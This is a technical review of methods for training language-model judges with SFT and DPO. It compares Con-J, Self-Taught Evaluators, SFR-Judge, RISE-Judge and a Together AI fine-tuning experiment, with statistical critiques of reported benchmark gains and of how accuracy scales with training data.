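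Removing the SFT term lowered Math accuracy by 3.7 points, which is odd because the term's weight was almost zero. Ye and colleagues connect the drop to the chosen judgements, which became much less likely on Math than on the other two datasets. The drop may also reflect chance, since two training runs of the same method may differ by a few points. The paper's significance tests compare models on the test items, so they don't measure variation between runs. Such variation would not explain the double-digit gains, but it might explain the smaller differences in the table.

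Con-J was about as accurate on all three datasets when trained to give only a verdict as when trained to give rationales too, although the rationales made it more robust to biased training data. Its advantage over the scalar reward model was 3 points on Creation and under 1 point on Math and Code, where it was not significant. Most of Con-J's gain over the untrained model therefore seems to come from the human labels, which the scalar model also used.

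### Self-Taught Evaluators: labels by construction

Con-J needs a human label for every response pair. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by generating pairs in which one answer is designed to be worse. A language model answers an instruction, then writes a slightly different instruction and a good answer to it. This second answer should be a bad response to the original instruction.

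For the train question, the altered instruction might change the arrival time from 11:15 to 11:25. The correct answer to the altered question is "1 hour 45 minutes", which is wrong for the original. This answer reads as well as a correct one, so a judge has to compare it with the question to find the error. The judge trained with altered instructions scored 83.8% on RewardBench, compared with 80.7% when the team asked directly for bad answers, possibly because deliberately bad answers are too easy to recognise.

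The team took 20,582 reasoning prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had Mixtral, an open-weight model, write both answers to each. For every pair, they sampled 15 judgements and kept one at random from those that agreed with the constructed label. If none agreed, they dropped the pair. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the judgements they had kept, used the fine-tuned model to write new judgements and repeated the process, starting each round of training from the original Llama model.

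Nobody checks the constructed labels. Mixtral may answer the original question wrongly, or the altered instruction may be so close to the original that both answers are acceptable. Dropping cases where no judgement agrees with the label probably removes some of these mistakes. It also removes correctly labelled cases that are too hard for the current judge, though a stronger judge may recover them in a later round.

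| Judge | RewardBench | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, untrained | 75.4 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| After round 1 | 83.9 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| After round 3 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 |
| After round 5 | 88.3 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |

Mixtral wrote both the answers and the judgements for the first round, which produced about two thirds of the overall gain. The name "self-taught" therefore fits only the later rounds, when the Llama judge was trained on its own output.

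The way the pairs were made may also have suited the benchmark. All the training prompts came from the reasoning category, yet the Reasoning score rose by only 2.5 points, while Chat Hard rose by 25.3. Chat Hard mainly tests whether an answer follows the user's exact instruction, and failure to do so is the fault built into the training pairs. Gains were much smaller on two datasets of human preferences. Agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, and consistent accuracy on HelpSteer2 rose from 56.5% to 60.6%.

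The team also ran the procedure on the human labels in HelpSteer2, whose training set has about 10,000 annotations. After one round, the judge trained on human labels scored 85.6% on RewardBench, against 83.9% for the judge trained on constructed labels. After four rounds, the scores were 87.0% and 87.7% respectively. The final difference is small and comes from a single set of runs, but it suggests that constructed labels can be roughly as useful as a modest number of human ones, at least on this benchmark.

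### Which Self-Taught Evaluator used DPO

The name refers to at least two models. The August 2024 paper uses only SFT in every round. But *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as iterative SFT and DPO, and lists a version based on Llama-3.1-70B that scored 90.0% on RewardBench. The DPO step most likely belongs to this later model.

The rise from 75.4% to 88.3% therefore came from SFT, which is evidence against any general claim that imitation cannot train a judge. The later score does not isolate the effect of DPO either, because the later version started from a considerably stronger model. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues measured 82.2% for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct before any judge training, nearly 7 points above the older Llama model.

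### SFR-Judge: three kinds of pair

Wang, Xu and colleagues used DPO with a likelihood term to train SFR-Judge, a family of judges with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters. Their 680,000 preference pairs came from about 20 existing datasets, some labelled by people and others by models. As well as comparing two answers, the judges learned to rate a single answer from 1 to 5 and to decide whether an answer meets a stated requirement. The training set mixed three kinds of pair:

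- Judgements with rationales made up 70% of the data, or about 476,000 pairs. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote 20 judgements of each case, and the team sorted them by whether the verdict matched the label.
- Verdicts alone made up 15%, or about 102,000 pairs. The team took the judgements above, deleted the rationales and changed the prompt to ask only for a verdict.
- Response deduction made up the other 15%. Here the prompt contains a correct judgement, and the model has to write the answer or answers it describes. The chosen output is the original text, and the rejected one is an attempt by the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

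The verdict-only pairs are there because a long rationale can drown out the verdict in the loss.

Response deduction reverses the usual task by having the model reconstruct a response from its judgement. For the train question, the prompt would contain the remark that answer B subtracts only 15 minutes from 11:40, and the model would have to write an answer with that mistake. Wang, Xu and colleagues intended this to teach the judge what kind of response receives a particular judgement. But the chosen and rejected texts come from different sources, so the model could also lower its loss by learning to recognise the style of the 8-billion-parameter model.

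The team tested the mixture by retraining the smallest judge with parts of it missing:

| Version of the 8B judge | Pairwise accuracy | Classification accuracy | Correlation with reference ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.3 | 82.4 | 0.55 |
| SFT only | 73.2 | 82.8 | 0.66 |
| Without verdict-only pairs | 76.3 | 84.3 | 0.68 |
| Without response deduction | 80.3 | 84.8 | 0.70 |
| All three kinds | 80.9 | 85.4 | 0.68 |

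Verdict-only pairs added 4.6 points of pairwise accuracy, even though the judges still wrote rationales during testing. Response deduction added only 0.6 points and slightly lowered the correlation with reference ratings, so the case for using it is weak. As in Con-J, SFT alone improved pairwise accuracy only slightly, but it produced most of the improvement in ratings.

Pairwise accuracy here is an average over seven benchmarks. On six of them, the team ran both orders of the answers and reported the better run, a more lenient measure than consistent accuracy. This probably helped the untrained model most, since it gave the same verdict in both orders on only 72% of pairs, compared with 89% for the trained judge.

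The trained judges can also skip the rationale at test time. When the 8-billion-parameter judge did so, its pairwise accuracy fell by less than a point, but its correlation with reference ratings dropped from 0.68 to 0.58. Con-J's result that rationales add no accuracy may therefore hold only for comparisons. A judge that rates a single answer has to supply its own standard because it has no second answer to compare it with.

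### Who writes the rejected judgement

Taking the chosen judgements from a strong model and the rejected ones from a weak model produced a worse judge when Wang, Xu and colleagues tried it early in their project. A judge trained on pairs from the 70-billion-parameter teacher alone averaged 78.8% on the pairwise benchmarks and gave the same verdict in both response orders on 85.9% of pairs. When the rejected judgements came from the 8-billion-parameter model instead, the figures fell to 77.6% and 80.7%.

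Wang, Xu and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, since two judgements from the same model are harder for the judge to tell apart. A related explanation is that two models differ in vocabulary and habits, so training can lower the loss by using these differences without improving the judge. The experiment compares only two training runs, but the drop in consistency is large enough to take seriously.

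*FairJudge* (2026) takes the chosen judgement from a stronger teacher and the rejected one from the current judge or a weaker one. As described, the label depends on which model wrote the judgement. If the teacher is wrong and the other model is right, DPO trains the judge towards the error. If both reach the same verdict, the judge can learn only from differences in the rationale, which may be useful if the teacher reasons better but may also be merely stylistic.

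### Labels, teachers and rationales compared

| | Con-J | Self-Taught Evaluators, 2024 paper | SFR-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the label | human annotators | altered instructions | existing datasets, labelled by people or models |
| Writer of the judgements | the starting model | Mixtral, then the judge itself | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct |
| Training examples | judgement pairs | single correct judgements | judgement, verdict and response pairs |
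| Test for a chosen judgement | correct verdict | correct verdict | correct verdict |

Human labels are the most expensive of these sources, but they are the natural choice when the judge has to learn a particular group's taste, as in creative writing. Pairs made by altering an instruction can teach the judge to recognise an answer that misses the question, but not to predict which of two good poems an editor would prefer.

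A stronger teacher helps small models most. With the same prompts, SFR-Judge training raised the 8-billion-parameter model from 71.3% to 80.9% on the pairwise benchmarks, about the same as the 80.8% its teacher scored without judge training. The 70-billion-parameter judge, which started from the teacher, rose only to 84.3%. Much of the small judge's gain may therefore come from catching up with its teacher. Con-J shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can also improve a great deal from its own judgements if it has enough human labels. Self-Taught Evaluators used no human labels, but the team tested the method only on a 70-billion-parameter model and acknowledge that the method needs a capable model to start with.

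All three methods select judgements by their verdicts, but a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a sound rationale. With two possible verdicts, a guess is right about half the time. If a judge finds the real error in half of its judgements and guesses in the rest, about a third of its correct verdicts are guesses. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 9,050 of Con-J's chosen judgements on Math, all with verdicts that GPT-4o also considered correct. It gave 5,869 (65%) full marks for both the accuracy of the rationale and its consistency with the verdict.

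Wang, Xu and colleagues did not check whether their teacher's rationales supported its verdicts. They argue that this did no harm, because GPT-4 later found that 83% of the statements in the 8-billion-parameter judge's critiques were correct, about the same as in critiques written by people, and 93% in the largest judge's. But this test measures whether statements are true, and a true statement can be a poor reason for a verdict. In the train question, for example, it is true that answer B shows its steps, but that does not justify preferring B when its answer is wrong by ten minutes.

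## A worked case: a judge trained on 5,400 pairs

SFR-Judge was trained on 680,000 pairs and Con-J on tens of thousands of labelled cases. Together AI's *Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* (2026) describes a much smaller experiment. The company used DPO to train two open-weight models on 5,407 pairs and reported that one of them then beat GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since superseded. Together AI sells the fine-tuning service it used, and on the same day it presented the experiment to customers as a recipe in a product announcement, *Together Evaluations now supports comparing top commercial APIs vs. open source models* (2026). It therefore had a commercial interest in a good result, but it published enough figures for readers to check the headline claim.

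### How the experiment worked

Together AI divided RewardBench 2 into 1,498 training examples and 297 test examples, with the same mix of domains in each. It then paired the chosen answer in each training example with every rejected one. Most examples have three rejected answers and yield three pairs, but some have more.

The domain sizes below are estimates, made by scaling the benchmark's six domains to 1,500 and 300 examples and rounding down, which reproduces both totals exactly. The last column is the average accuracy of four judges before training, and its figure for Ties is the total minus the other domains.

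| Domain | Training examples | Training pairs | Test examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 382 | 1,146 | 76 | 85.2% |
| Precise instructions | 128 | 384 | 25 | 32.5% |
| Maths | 147 | 441 | 29 | 77.4% |
| Safety | 361 | 1,083 | 72 | 91.3% |
| Focus | 398 | 1,194 | 79 | 10.1% |
| Ties | 82 | 1,159 | 16 | about 20% |

By this estimate, the Ties domain supplied 21% of the training pairs from 5.5% of the examples. Each of its questions, such as the one about rainbow colours, came with about 14 wrong answers. The 5,407 pairs are also less varied than they might seem, because they cover only 1,498 prompts and use each chosen answer at least three times.

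The 5,400 pairs are pairs of responses rather than pairs of judgements. In one of them, a user asks why the padlock lights on an HP laptop are flashing. The preferred answer calls the lights a diagnostic code for a fault, and the rejected one calls them a security feature. Together AI argues that a model trained to write preferred answers will also favour them as a judge. The experiment rests on this assumption and includes no judge trained on pairs of judgements for comparison.

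Together AI trained both models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. For a layer of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, LoRA at rank 16 trains a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix and adds their product to the layer, so it trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The company set beta to 0.1 and the learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁶, and ran three passes through the data (epochs). Training took about 1.5 hours for gpt-oss 120B and four hours for Qwen3 235B.

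During training, gpt-oss's loss fell and its "reward accuracy", which in DPO is the share of pairs with a positive margin, rose. The rise shows that the model came to favour the chosen answers when generating text, but it doesn't show whether its verdicts improved.

In the test, each judge compared the chosen answer with one rejected answer per example, in both orders. The instructions listed five criteria, including accuracy, completeness and safety, and asked for a justification of two or three sentences. The test ran on Together AI's *LLM evaluations* service, which, according to its documentation, records a tie when the two verdicts differ. Together AI divided the number of wins for the chosen answer by 297, so a tie counted as a failure. A judge guessing at random would score about 25%. The scores are not comparable with published RewardBench 2 results, which come from choosing among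 four answers.

### The results as counts

| Judge | Chosen answer won | Rejected answer won | Ties | Accuracy before training | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 186 | 63 | 48 | 62.63% | 182 correct (61.28%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 183 | 43 | 71 | 61.62% | – |
| gpt-oss 120B | 172 | 57 | 68 | 57.91% | 186 correct (62.63%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 149 | 54 | 94 | 50.17% | – |

The trained gpt-oss judge got 186 examples right and GPT-5.2 got 183, so the headline lead is three examples. Untrained Qwen3 also got 186, so it could already have served as an open judge as accurate as GPT-5.2 on this test. DPO reduced its score by four. Across the two trained models, correct results rose from 358 to 368 out of 594, an average gain of 1.7 percentage points.

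Most of the cost saving doesn't depend on training either. Together AI calculates that gpt-oss is 15.3 times cheaper than GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 12.4 times cheaper. Both ratios match the listed prices if 90% of the tokens are input, which is reasonable for a judge that reads two long answers and writes a few sentences.

### What a lead of three examples can show

The standard error of a score p on n examples is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.626 and n = 297, it is 2.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 68%. GPT-5.2's score is one point away, well inside that range.

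Both judges were scored on the same examples, so a paired comparison is more precise. Examples that both judges got right, or both got wrong, don't favour either judge. McNemar's test therefore uses only the examples that exactly one judge got right, and calculates the probability that fair coin flips would produce a split at least as uneven.

The published totals give the difference between the two sides of that split, which is three, but not the number of examples in it. If the trained gpt-oss and GPT-5.2 differed on only three examples, and gpt-oss was right on all three, the p-value would be 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. If they differed on 23 and gpt-oss was right on 13, it would be 0.68. Every split with a difference of three gives a p-value well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the lead is not evidence that the trained judge is better.

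The improvement of gpt-oss over its untrained version is more promising, at 14 examples or 4.7 points. Whether it is statistically significant depends on how many results training changed. If training changed 40, 27 for the better and 13 for the worse, the p-value would be about 0.04. With 60 changes, split 37 to 23, it would be about 0.09. The test service saves both verdicts on every example in a results file, so anyone with the files for the two versions could count the changes. Even a significant result would come from a single training run, and a second run with a different random seed might gain less.

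*Open-Source AI Judges Beat GPT-5.2*, a trade-news report (Crawford, 2026), gives the trained gpt-oss a lead over GPT-5.2 of 10.3 points on maths and 6.3 points on Focus. These leads correspond to three of 29 examples and five of 79, which supports the estimated domain sizes. Even if the trained judge was right on every example that GPT-5.2 got right in these domains, the p-values would be 0.25 and 0.06. The two leads add up to eight examples, but the overall lead is three, so the trained judge must have been five examples behind GPT-5.2 on the other four domains combined.

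The ranking also depends on how ties are treated. Before training, Qwen3 had three more wins than GPT-5.2 but chose the wrong answer in both orders 20 more times. GPT-5.2 scores 73.6% and Qwen3 70.7% if ties get half credit, and 81.0% and 74.7% if ties are excluded. Counting ties as failures is defensible, since a judge that reverses itself hasn't identified the better answer. But a developer who can send ties to a human reviewer may prefer GPT-5.2 because it made fewer consistent errors. Counting ties as failures also makes it unclear what gpt-oss gained from training. It had 68 ties beforehand, so it could have added 14 wins by becoming more consistent, without correcting any of its 57 wrong verdicts.

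### Training and testing on one benchmark

The training and test examples don't overlap, but the same procedures produced them. For more than half of the Factuality domain, Malik and colleagues used answers from models they had instructed to make subtle errors. They found that reward models spot such errors more easily than natural ones. A model trained on several hundred of these examples may learn what the artificial errors look like, which would help it on the test set but much less elsewhere.

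GPT-5.2 had no such training and worked from the prompt alone. The comparison is relevant to a company whose future cases will closely resemble its labelled ones, but it is weak evidence that the trained model would judge other material better.

Together AI also describes the labels as human preferences and the benchmark as a measure of agreement with people rather than correctness. Malik and colleagues designed the benchmark to measure correctness because they consider preference labels subjective. A high score therefore doesn't show that a judge can predict people's preferences.

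### Why Focus averaged 10%

The Focus domain makes up 27% of the test set but accounts for 57% of the untrained judges' failures. Together AI attributes this to subjectivity, since reasonable people can disagree about quality and relevance.

The way Malik and colleagues built the domain contradicts this. They had a language model alter each user's prompt slightly, and used answers to the altered prompts as the rejected answers. In one example, the user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The chosen answer gives the arguments on each side. The three rejected answers may be well written, but they discuss post-war diplomacy, environmental damage and changes in American public opinion instead.

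Malik and colleagues checked the method but not every item, so some labels may be wrong. Still, the general-purpose models they prompted as judges did well on Focus, scoring from 80.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 92.1% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), even though they had to pick the right answer from four.

Subjectivity would also have produced scores above 10%. Judges choosing at random would average 25%, and judges with firm tastes unrelated to the labels would average about 50%. Swapped labels are not a good explanation either, because a capable judge would then have picked the "rejected" answer on 60 or more of the 79 Focus examples, but GPT-5.2 did so on only 43 examples in the entire test.

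A more likely explanation is that the judges never saw the user's question. The test service uses placeholders to insert material from a dataset, and the published instructions tell the judge to read the original prompt but contain no placeholder for it. Without the question, a judge can't tell whether an essay on the bomb's environmental effects is more relevant than one on the arguments for using it. It would have little basis for choosing except the order of the answers, which would produce many ties.

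The other domains fit this explanation. The judges also did badly on precise instructions and Ties, where assessing an answer requires the question. For example, a judge can't tell whether "red" is correct without knowing what the user asked. They did well on safety, factuality and maths, where a refusal, a false statement or a mistake in the working is often visible in the answer itself.

This evidence is circumstantial, because the code may have supplied the question in some other way. If it didn't, about 120 of the 297 test examples were close to useless, and the trained judge's lead of five on Focus did not come from recognising relevant answers.

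### What a stronger replication would include

The easiest check is to add the question to the judging prompt and retest the untrained models. If their accuracy on Focus rises to 80% or more, the missing question was the problem. Together AI has since shut down its evaluation service, so a replication would need its own test code.

It would also need more test examples. If two judges differ on 15% of examples, a paired test needs about 470 examples for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points. For a difference of one point, it needs about 12,000, far more than RewardBench 2 contains. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) makes better use of the same benchmark. It leaves out Ties, reserves 100 examples from each other domain for development, and tests on the remaining 1,263. The judges see the prompt with four shuffled answers, and the reported score is the average of three runs. Averaging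 reduces the effect of randomness in a judge's verdicts, but not the error from having a limited set of questions.

A replication should test whether DPO on response pairs helps at all by training several judges on the same 1,498 examples. One group would train on response pairs and another on judgement pairs, each with several random seeds. A third group, trained by SFT on the chosen answers alone, would show whether the rejected answers contribute anything. Limiting every example to three pairs would stop the Ties domain from dominating. A separate validation set could determine the number of epochs, since Malik and colleagues saw no strong benefit from a third epoch when they trained scalar reward models. The closed model's prompt should include some labelled examples, so that it also has information about how the benchmark works.

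The final test should use another benchmark, such as JudgeBench, with answers from models that did not contribute to the training data. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether trained judges still work on answers from newer and older models and on unfamiliar questions. For each comparison, the published results should include how many examples only the first judge got right and how many only the second did, because a paired test needs both numbers.

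## How accuracy changes with the number of pairs

Few papers train the same judge on several amounts of data, so most claims about how many pairs a judge needs come from comparing judges that also differ in starting model, labels and loss. The existing accuracy curves cover different ranges of dataset size, and only some come from DPO. Others come from SFT or scalar reward models.

### A few hundred labels

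Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, gave several methods the same 256 human labels and tested them with four judges on three benchmarks: JudgeBench, the safety preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF, and the adversarial part of LLMBar, in which the worse answer looks better on the surface.

The methods included LoRA and a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the human label from the judge's internal activations. The probe has one weight for each layer of the judge plus a constant, and it leaves the judge unchanged. The table gives accuracy in percent.

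| Method | LLMBar | JudgeBench | PKU-SafeRLHF | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own verdict | 43.7 | 54.7 | 66.7 | 55.0 |
| Probe | 77.4 | 53.7 | 59.2 | 63.4 |
| LoRA | 88.1 | 53.7 | 75.3 | 72.4 |

With LoRA, training on 256 labels doubled accuracy on LLMBar but did not improve it on JudgeBench. Answer length probably explains much of the difference. A classifier given only the lengths of the two answers correctly predicts 80% of the labels on LLMBar but 52% on JudgeBench. A few hundred labels are enough for a judge to learn that the shorter answer usually wins, but not to learn to check difficult reasoning.

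Length doesn't explain all of the probes' accuracy. In a related test with 50 judges, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, and a larger probe still predicted 68.6% of the LLMBar labels correctly, against 50.7% when they shuffled the labels. But what the probes learned was specific to the benchmark, since the accuracy of a probe fitted on LLMBar fell by 29 points on RewardBench 2.

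The LoRA result is not evidence about DPO, because the paper lists the adapter's settings but not its training loss. The paper mentions a "verdict-format objective" for a separate experiment, in which the team retrained all the weights of a 24-billion-parameter judge. This objective is most likely SFT on the correct verdict, and the LoRA judges may have been trained the same way.

That experiment used 3,349 labels, 13 times as many, and the judge's accuracy on 590 held-out items fell from 70.0% to 65.9%. Accuracy fell by almost 15 points on the safety items and rose by 2.5 points on the rest. Mukherjee and Sitaram didn't tune the training settings, so the drop may be due to poor settings rather than a lack of labels.

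In another experiment, the team used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on response pairs from RewardBench 2, labelled by a 7-billion-parameter judge. The trained model's accuracy on held-out pairs was 88.0% with 128 training pairs, 90.0% with 256, and 92.3% with both 512 and 1,387. The model seems to learn very quickly, but response length alone predicts 96% of the labels in the team's version of the benchmark, so these results may mostly show how few pairs DPO needs to teach a rule about length.

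### A few thousand examples

In *Optimizing Alignment with Less*, Seraj, Mohajeri and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to grade single answers the way GPT-4 does. On mathematical reasoning, the correlation with GPT-4's scores rose from 0.31 before training to 0.54 with 2,000 judgement pairs and 0.63 with 4,900. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it rose from 0.29 to 0.36 with 2,400 pairs and 0.43 with 6,700. Training on a more balanced selection of 2,200 pairs also gave a correlation of 0.43.

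The team changed how it made the pairs as well as how many it used, so these results don't form a single curve. GPT-4 wrote the chosen judgements in the sets of 2,000 and 2,400 pairs, while the Llama model wrote them in the others, using GPT-4's feedback as a hint. The experiment does show that a few thousand pairs can bring a judge much closer to one grader's scale, which is a narrower task than recognising the better answer in general.

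*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows a clearer trend, but for SFT. In this system, one model writes a rubric, a short list of criteria for the case at hand, and a judge uses it to compare the two answers. Both models start from Qwen3-8B. The team trained the judge to imitate a much larger model's judgements, using from 1,000 to 20,000 examples. The judge improved markedly up to 3,000 examples and then stayed level.

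The rubric writer needed even fewer training examples. An untrained judge using the writer's rubrics averaged 85.6% accuracy across three benchmarks when the writer was trained on 1,000 examples, and 86.0% when it was trained on 12,000.

Although 3,000 examples were enough for this system, they may not be enough for judges in general, because training had little left to add here. Before any judge training, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.4% without rubrics and 85.8% with them. SFT on 3,000 judgements then raised the average to 87.0%, so the rubrics supplied 9.4 of the 10.6 points gained. SFT slightly lowered the score on RM-Bench, which tests whether differences in style mislead a judge, from 86.1% to 85.8%. A judge that has to work out its own criteria has more to learn and may need more examples.

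### RISE-Judge: two stages and twelve checkpoints

The most detailed curve for DPO comes from Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*. Their judge, RISE-Judge, starts from Qwen2.5-32B-Base, a model without chat training. The team took labelled response pairs from existing datasets on mathematics, chat and safety, and trained the judge in two stages:

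1. GPT-4o judges each response pair in both orders. The judging instructions vary in wording, criteria and language.
2. If GPT-4o picks the labelled answer both times, its judgement becomes an SFT example. These examples teach the base model to analyse the answers step by step and to finish with a readable verdict.
3. Cases that GPT-4o judged wrongly or inconsistently go to the DPO stage. The model from the SFT stage writes six judgements of each, which the team sorts by verdict, as in Con-J.
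4. DPO trains the model on pairs of correct and incorrect judgements, with β = 0.1 and a likelihood term weighted by α = 0.2.

SFT therefore uses the easy cases and DPO the hard ones. GPT-4o may have disagreed with some labels because they were wrong. Those cases also go to DPO, which then trains the judge towards the errors.

The team compared four versions on RewardBench:

| Starting model | Training | RewardBench |
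|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base | SFT | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | DPO | 91.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base | SFT, then DPO | 92.7 |

DPO added 4.8 points to the chat model and 5.0 points to the SFT model. The effect of SFT is harder to determine because the first two rows have different starting models. SFT brought a base model without chat training to about the level of the chat model, which may be a large improvement over the base model.

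The full method beat DPO alone by 0.9 points. A RewardBench score averages four sections, two of which have fewer than 500 pairs, so a score of 92.7 has a 95% margin of sampling error of about 1.1 points. The gain is smaller than that margin, so the SFT stage may add nothing for a model that already has chat training.

Yu and colleagues tested how much data each stage needs by comparing 12 checkpoints, one for each combination of 0, 10,000 or 20,000 SFT examples with 0, 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 DPO pairs. The four without SFT started from the chat model. Scores generally rose with more of either kind of data, but going from 20,000 to 40,000 DPO pairs made no clear difference, and the team settled on 20,000 SFT examples and 20,000 DPO pairs.

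RISE-Judge matched the largest SFR-Judge on RewardBench, at 92.7%, using 40,000 training examples rather than 680,000. However, SFR-Judge started from a lower score, 84.0% in the same comparison, and was also trained to rate and classify single answers. RISE-Judge did much worse on harder benchmarks.

Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version on more data, 40,000 SFT examples and 33,000 DPO pairs, and it reached 88.2%. They say a smaller model needs more training data. This is plausible, but they report only one dataset size for the small model.

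Accuracy also levelled off for a second DPO judge, EvalPlanner, but rose further with a second round of training. EvalPlanner, described in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025), writes a plan for evaluating the answers and then follows it. A 70-billion-parameter version scored 92.3% on RewardBench after training on 5,000 response pairs, and 92.5% after one round of DPO on all 22,000 or so. It scored 93.9% when it was trained on the first 5,000, wrote new judgements of the remaining cases, and was then trained on those with a second round of DPO.

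Quadrupling the data in one round added 0.2 points, while splitting the same data into two rounds added another 1.4. One possible reason is that, as the judge improves, it stops making some of the mistakes in the rejected judgements, so training against those mistakes teaches it little. The differences are close to the margin of error, so one comparison is not enough to confirm this explanation.

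### The case for larger datasets

Wang, Xu and colleagues, who built SFR-Judge, argue that earlier judges generalise poorly because developers trained them by SFT, on small datasets, for only a few types of evaluation. SFR-Judge changed all three at once, so its results can't show how many of its 680,000 pairs it needed. Their claim doesn't conflict with the RISE-Judge curve, which measures one type of evaluation on one benchmark. A dataset may be large enough to train a judge to compare two chat answers and still contain no examples of rating a summary from 1 to 5.

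In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) went further in the same direction. They collected 2.5 million examples to train their judge, FARE, on five tasks: comparing answers, rating them, finding the wrong step in a solution, checking an answer against a reference, and checking one without a reference. Several members of the team also worked on SFR-Judge.

Like Self-Taught Evaluators, the training method used repeated rounds of SFT on the model's own correct judgements, but each round used new cases and started from the current model instead of the original one. The table compares the 20-billion-parameter judge with gpt-oss-20B, its starting model.

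| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 89.9 | 90.5 | 0.6 |
| PPE Correctness | 71.7 | 74.4 | 2.7 |
| JudgeBench | 59.4 | 64.3 | 4.9 |
| When2Call (tool use) | 61.3 | 76.7 | 15.3 |

The gain from the same 2.5 million examples ranged from almost nothing to 15 points. It was largest on tool use, for which the team had made extra training data by putting errors into correct function calls. The starting model still mattered more than the judge training on JudgeBench, where the larger gpt-oss-120B scored 70.3% without such training.

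The longest curve of accuracy against number of pairs is for a scalar reward model. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a seed model on a small, carefully checked dataset and then added public preference pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss throughout. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not raise the average score above the seed model's. When people and language models checked the pairs first, the score kept rising, and it rose most in the stage that added the most data.

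The final run of this experiment drew on a mixture of 16 million pairs. After training on about 290,000 of them (1.8%), an 8-billion-parameter model already scored higher than the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Most of the gain over older models therefore came early, although the score kept improving.

Random labelling errors can't easily explain why the unchecked pairs added nothing. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random, the average update at the start of training is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, or 0.4 when 30% of labels are wrong. That slows learning, but with enough pairs the correct labels still outweigh the wrong ones. A flat curve over 12 million pairs suggests that the errors followed a pattern, such as the biases of whichever model labelled the data, or that the pairs mostly repeated what the seed model had already learned.

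Liu, Zeng and colleagues took pairs that had failed the check, swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and added them to the training data. Their best model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8% to 88.6%, which is direct evidence that many labels were the wrong way round. Wrong labels should harm a generative judge too.

How accuracy changes with the number of pairs depends on the test, even with a fixed dataset and loss. *WorldPM* (2025) describes scalar preference models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 million pairs from public forums. Their ability to detect deceptive answers improved steadily with more data and larger models. On questions with definite answers, only the larger models improved. Tests of subjective preference showed no upward trend.

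### What a plateau can mean

One of several possible causes of RISE-Judge's plateau at 20,000 DPO pairs is that its RewardBench score had little room to rise. The final judge scored 98.8% on the Reasoning section, so a perfect score there would have raised its overall score by only 0.3 points. More than half of the remaining shortfall was in Chat Hard. If the extra 20,000 pairs mainly improved the judge's mathematics, its RewardBench score could hardly have risen.

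RewardBench scores above about 80% are also a poor guide to performance on other benchmarks. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to above 90%, average scores on seven newer benchmarks did not consistently rise. A model can therefore keep improving on other benchmarks after its RewardBench score levels off, and a gain on RewardBench may not carry over to any other test.

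A curve may also look flat because it covers too narrow a range of dataset sizes. Learning curves often follow a power law, in which each doubling of the data removes a fixed share of the avoidable error. As an illustration, suppose a judge trained on 10,000 pairs has 5 points of avoidable error, and each doubling removes 19% of the remainder. Going from 20,000 to 40,000 pairs then gains 0.8 points, which is less than the margin of error on RewardBench, but going from 40,000 to 400,000 gains another 1.6 points. Accuracy may therefore still be rising even if one doubling shows no visible gain.

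The starting model can also limit the number of judgement pairs, because cases it always gets wrong yield none. The model that writes RISE-Judge's DPO data makes six attempts at each case. If it has a 5% chance of reaching the right verdict on some type of case, all six attempts fail 74% of the time, so collecting more cases of this type adds few pairs.

The data source matters as well. Yu and colleagues drew all their DPO pairs from the same pool, so their plateau applies to more data of that kind. Different pairs from the same cases might still help. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) built two training sets from about 12,000 cases and trained judges on each with SFT followed by DPO. They ranked judgements only by verdict in the first set, and also by how well the rationale supported the verdict in the second. A judge based on Qwen3-8B had 48.3% consistent accuracy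 on JudgeBench with the first set and 52.0% with the second.

That is a difference of 13 pairs out of 350, and Xu, Nguyen and colleagues measured 52.3% for Qwen3-8B without judge training in their own set-up. The result is therefore weak evidence that better-built pairs can raise accuracy past a plateau, though the second set also did better on RM-Bench, by 2.7 points.

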